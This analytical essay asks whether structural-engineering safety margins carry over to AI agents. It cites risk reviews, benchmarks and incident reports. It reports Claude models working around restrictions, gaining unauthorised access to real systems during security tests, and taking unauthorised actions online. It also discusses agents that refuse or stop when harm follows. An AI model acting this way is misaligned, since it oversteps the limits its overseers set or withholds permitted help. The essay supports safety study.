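Designers can set a margin that allows for selection, and they often do. One way is to limit the search with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1 percent of a trusted distribution of actions. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution. If an action from the trusted distribution has a 0.135 percent chance of a dangerous error, the quantilizer therefore has at most a 13.5 percent chance of choosing one with such an error. This bound is weak, but it holds even if the agent ranks a million actions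 and the errors have a heavy tail.

Security engineers go further and assume from the start that an attacker will look for the weakest point. They choose the length of a cryptographic key according to how many guesses an attacker could make. An attacker who can try 2^80 keys has about a 1 in 280 trillion chance of finding a particular 128-bit key. If computers become 1,000 times faster, ten more bits restore the original margin. A few extra bits can offset a large increase in guesses because each bit halves the attacker's chance, much as each added unit of dike height divides the flood risk by a constant factor. The calculation fails if the attacker steals the key or finds a quicker method than guessing.

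Hard constraints don't depend on the agent's estimates. If an agent has no access to a payment system, it can't send money through that system, however much it overestimates the benefit. But a constraint only covers the routes its designer thought of, and an agent that searches more widely is more likely to find another. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents in which its model Claude mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping. Designers who rely on a constraint therefore have to test it with an agent that searches at least as widely as the one they intend to deploy, and repeat the test whenever they give the agent more computing power or new tools.

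## What do structures have that learning agents lack?

An agent can defeat a margin by searching for errors in it, but engineering margins also depend on conditions unrelated to search. Engineers have long records of similar structures and can trust their measurements. A finished structure changes slowly, and when it fails, others usually don't fail with it. More strength nearly always makes it safer. Learning agents meet some of these conditions slightly less well than structures do and barely meet others.

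### A record of service

Building-code writers have seen too few collapses to measure very low failure rates directly, but they have decades of data on loads and materials. These data apply to a new roof because its steel and the snow that falls on it resemble those already recorded.

A new AI model has only a short record. If a tester sees no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble the situations in which the model will be used.

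METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against its developers' intentions. But METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

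A few weeks without a disaster are good evidence against frequent disasters but poor evidence against rare ones. A model that causes a disaster once a week on average has about a 2 percent chance of going four weeks without one. For a model that averages one disaster a year, the chance is 93 percent.

In August, Anthropic argued that the risk from misalignment in its models was still low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used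 only Anthropic's internal report.

A margin that comes from limited abilities shrinks as models improve, and testers are finding it harder to measure what remains. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

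The best reply is that a new model has much in common with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with the company's earlier models as one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. That is reasonable, but one limitation the report lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Bridge designers made this kind of mistake when they relied on the good record of earlier suspension bridges while building ever more slender decks. In 1940, four months after it opened, the Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in a wind of about 40 miles per hour.

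An agent's failures are also hard to count. A collapsed bridge is difficult to overlook, but a developer has to search logs for an agent's misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The fourth was in relevant transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incidents as serious.

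Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the larger search included many transcripts in which such an incident was very unlikely. Structural engineers avoid this problem by counting failures per building per year, but developers have no agreed unit for agents.

More years of use could reduce the gap in track record between structures and learning agents, but the lack of a theory for agents is closer to a difference in kind. An engineer can combine snow data with steel tests to predict the safety of an unbuilt roof. Nobody has a comparable formula that uses measurements of a new model's parts to predict how often it will misbehave.

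### Who measures the uncertainty and the stakes?

Engineers get the snow load for a roof from weather stations and the strength of its steel from test machines, and neither measurement depends on the roof. A pessimistic agent, by contrast, sets its margin from its own estimate of u, the uncertainty in an action's reward.

Suppose a designer sets the conservatism strength k at 3.09, so that the true reward should fall below the agent's cautious estimate only once in 1,000 cases. In an unfamiliar situation, the actual spread of the errors may be four times the agent's estimate, u. With the same k, the true reward then falls below the cautious estimate with probability Φ(−3.09/4), or about 22 percent.

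If u comes from the disagreement among several models trained on the same data, the models can agree closely on the same wrong answer where the data are missing. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) notes a similar weakness in the probabilities that neural networks attach to their predictions. These probabilities don't fully represent uncertainty, so a monitor that relies on them isn't guaranteed to catch errors.

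Language models also have trouble adjusting to the stakes, as they showed when they kept answering despite high penalties for mistakes. Developers can't easily test this ability because most safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) hardly measure stakes. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. About 79 percent mainly or only reported how often a model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and just 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The review counted 170 benchmarks that tested known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance, and only two that looked for entirely unforeseen risks.

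A pass rate can be misleading even about how often users will see harmful answers. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by the share of real queries in that category:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. Sexual requests were also far more common in a sample of real conversations, at 5.9 percent compared with 0.05 percent for self-harm. The formula gives an exposure of about 1 in 90,000 queries for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, an 800-fold difference. The figure for sexual content in the paper's table is lower and doesn't follow from the formula. Exposure also doesn't measure the severity of harm, since one answer that encourages self-harm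 could do more damage than many sexual stories.

An agent can also receive false information about the stakes. In the four security incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the open internet. An agent that scaled its caution to this information would have used very little caution.

False information doesn't explain every such case. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. More accurate information about the stakes would have addressed only some of these causes.

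Designers can avoid some of these problems by measuring the stakes outside the agent. Ordinary software can read the size of a payment, count the recipients of an email or check whether an action is reversible, and then apply a stricter limit without relying on the agent's judgment. Hsu and colleagues' classes of action for financial agents partly work this way. Structures and agents therefore differ mostly in degree in how well their stakes can be measured, although software can't measure many harms, such as bad advice, as easily.

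Uncertainty in unfamiliar situations is harder to measure from outside. The makers of the US snow map knew which mountain peaks their data didn't cover and left them to individual studies. Nobody has a reliable record of which situations a large model's training covered, so the agent and its designer may both fail to detect when a situation is unfamiliar to it.

### Models and tools that keep changing

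A bridge that passed its inspection last year is nearly the same bridge this year. Safety engineers rely on this stability when they write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that once engineers have checked a system against fixed requirements, a traditional safety case changes little until the next design change or certification. Developers of large AI models, however, discover many of the models' abilities only after training. The company that runs an agent may also depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

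These changes can keep a service record from ever becoming long enough to show that failures are rare. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions a day. It would need 150 days to complete the 3 million failure-free actions that would show a failure rate below one in a million. If the provider replaces the model every 90 days and the operator has to start counting again each time, the operator can never show a rate below about 1 in 600,000.

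The risk can also change while the model stays the same. An assistant that drafts payments for a clerk becomes much more dangerous when its operator lets it send them. It may then also face new situations, such as invoices that fraudsters write to fool it.

Structures change as well. Lorries get heavier, and an office floor may become an archive full of paper. Engineers then reassess the structure for its new use, and an operator can likewise treat each new model or tool as a design change that needs fresh tests. The operator can also ask the provider to keep the old version available during testing. The difference between structures and agents is therefore largely one of degree, though it is wide. Retraining a model can change its other behaviours in ways the developer can't calculate, unlike the shift in loads when an engineer adds a beam.

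### When every copy fails at once

Structural codes set a reliability target for each building separately. This works fairly well when failures are independent. A misread drawing in one town, for example, doesn't weaken a roof in another. Copies of one model, however, share the same flaws, so a single kind of input may trigger the same failure in all of them.

Suppose 10,000 copies of an agent each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a failure that costs 100,000 euros. On average, 10 copies fail each year, and the total loss is a million euros. If the failures are independent, the chance of even 100 in one year is negligible. But suppose a share f of each copy's failures comes from a common cause that makes every copy fail together. The average loss is still a million euros a year, but each year there is a chance of f/1,000 of losing a billion euros at once.

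| Share of failures from a common cause | Average failures a year | Yearly chance that all 10,000 copies fail together | Failure rate per copy needed to make that chance 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Practically zero | – |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

A regulator who checks only each copy's failure rate can't distinguish these rows. A company might easily afford to lose a million euros a year but go bankrupt after losing a billion in a day. To set a useful target, the regulator also needs to know f and the number of copies.

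Using one copy of an agent to check another also protects less when their errors have common causes. If two independent agents each miss a dangerous action once in 1,000 times, both miss it once in a million times. If a tenth of each agent's misses come from a cause they share, both miss it about once in 10,000 times, or 100 times as often.

The common cause may lie outside the model. All four of Anthropic's security incidents happened in misconfigured tests from the same partner company.

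Structures can also fail from a common cause. An earthquake shakes a whole city, and three of the eight cooling towers at Ferrybridge fell in the same gale. If each of 10,000 buildings has a 1 percent chance of collapse in 50 years, an average of 100 will collapse in that time, but many of them could collapse in the same minute. Here too, structures and agents differ in degree, although identical copies of an agent that receive the same message within seconds are an extreme case.

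Operators can reduce f by using models from different developers, though those models may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. They can also release an update to 1 percent of the copies first, so that a flaw that appears immediately affects 100 agents instead of 10,000. This doesn't help against a flaw that stays hidden until a rare event triggers it, but a limit on the copies' combined hourly spending would still cap the loss.

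### Is there a safe direction?

An engineer who is unsure about a beam can usually make it stronger, but more material isn't always safer. In a reinforced concrete beam, steel bars near the bottom resist stretching while the concrete at the top resists crushing. With a moderate amount of steel, the steel yields before the concrete crushes, so an overloaded beam sags and cracks visibly. If there is too much steel, the concrete crushes first and the beam fails suddenly.

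The table applies the standard theory to a beam 300 millimetres wide, with its steel bars 500 millimetres below the top. The concrete crushes at a stress of 30 newtons per square millimetre, and the steel yields at 500.

| Area of steel | Bending strength | Stretch of the steel when the beam fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 mm² | 444 kNm | 3.6 times its stretch at yield |
| 4,000 mm² | 778 kNm | 1.1 times |
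| 6,000 mm² | 861 kNm | 0.8 times |

Tripling the steel in reinforced concrete roughly doubles its strength but removes most of the warning before failure. Codes therefore limit the amount of steel or require the bars to stretch by a minimum amount before the concrete crushes. Designers know this exception well and can check for it with a short calculation.

An agent can cause harm by stopping or refusing. One that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some patients with no usable record, and one that refuses to explain the signs of a stroke may delay treatment. Yet designers of agents often treat doing nothing, or refusing a request, as the equivalent of extra strength in a structure, and many safety benchmarks score refusals as successes.

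Let A be the harm from acting when that is a mistake, B the harm from failing to act when action was needed, and e the chance that acting is a mistake. Acting has the lower expected harm if e·A is less than (1 − e)·B, or

e < B / (A + B)

An agent that knows only that the stakes are high can't tell whether to hold back, because that depends on how the harm from acting wrongly (A) compares with the harm from wrongly holding back (B). If A is 100 and B is 1, the agent should act only when the chance of a mistake is below about 1 percent. If A rises to 1,000, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent, so higher stakes call for more restraint, as they do in a building code. But if B also rises tenfold, the limit returns to about 1 percent, and if only B rises, the agent should act more readily than before.

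An agent differs in kind from a beam because its safe direction depends on the case. But engineers in other fields have long worked without a single safe direction. A train can usually stop when a signal fails, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers provide backup systems that keep it flying. Designers of agents can also build a safe way out of many tasks, for example by keeping the original records until a transfer is complete or by passing an urgent question to a nurse. This takes more work than adding a refusal, and passing on the question only works if a nurse is available.

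### The model or the whole system?

Many of the remedies above change something around the model, such as its permissions or the people who supervise it. Some safety engineers think the comparison with structures looks weak mainly because AI developers apply engineering methods to the model alone. Mohseni and colleagues similarly call safety a property of a whole system and say that a single component can only be more or less dependable. An undependable component may be acceptable if the rest of the system catches its errors.

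Feakins, Habli and Morgan defend the transfer in most detail in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). British nuclear engineers have used formal safety cases since 1965, and other industries later adopted them. AI developers have borrowed the term, but Feakins and colleagues object that developers mostly use safety cases to argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the argument for its safety.

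On this view, work on safety should begin before training and continue until the model is retired. Developers might change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons or, before building a model, consider the danger of a design whose reasoning is hard to follow. Feakins and colleagues also argue that a developer's working culture matters for powerful models as well as weaker ones. They think it probably matters more for powerful models, whose workings are harder to inspect.

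This answers the problem of changing models well, because a safety case that covers a system's whole life has to be updated whenever the system changes. It also helps with common-cause failures and safe ways out, which depend heavily on how operators use a model. The security incidents support it too, since a correctly configured test environment would have kept the models off the internet whatever their tendencies.

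A safety case does less to make up for the lack of evidence. Feakins and colleagues themselves warn against "paper safety", in which a safety case merely approves what a company has already decided. Lee and colleagues note that AI safety cases often have to argue that a system is no worse than an existing one, which may itself never have been certified. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis of car software in which about 40 percent of the safety methods did not apply to machine learning.

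Ajeya Cotra, who investigates AI risks at METR, doubts that developers' claims can yet be checked this way. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to spend less time judging safety cases and more time testing specific hypotheses and publishing the results.

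The two positions are compatible. A safety case can show which evidence is missing, and investigators can then try to produce it. But safety engineers in older industries usually had physical theories and failure data to support their arguments, and organising an argument better won't produce these for AI. Until they exist, an operator can be more confident about limiting the damage an agent can do than about estimating how often it will fail.
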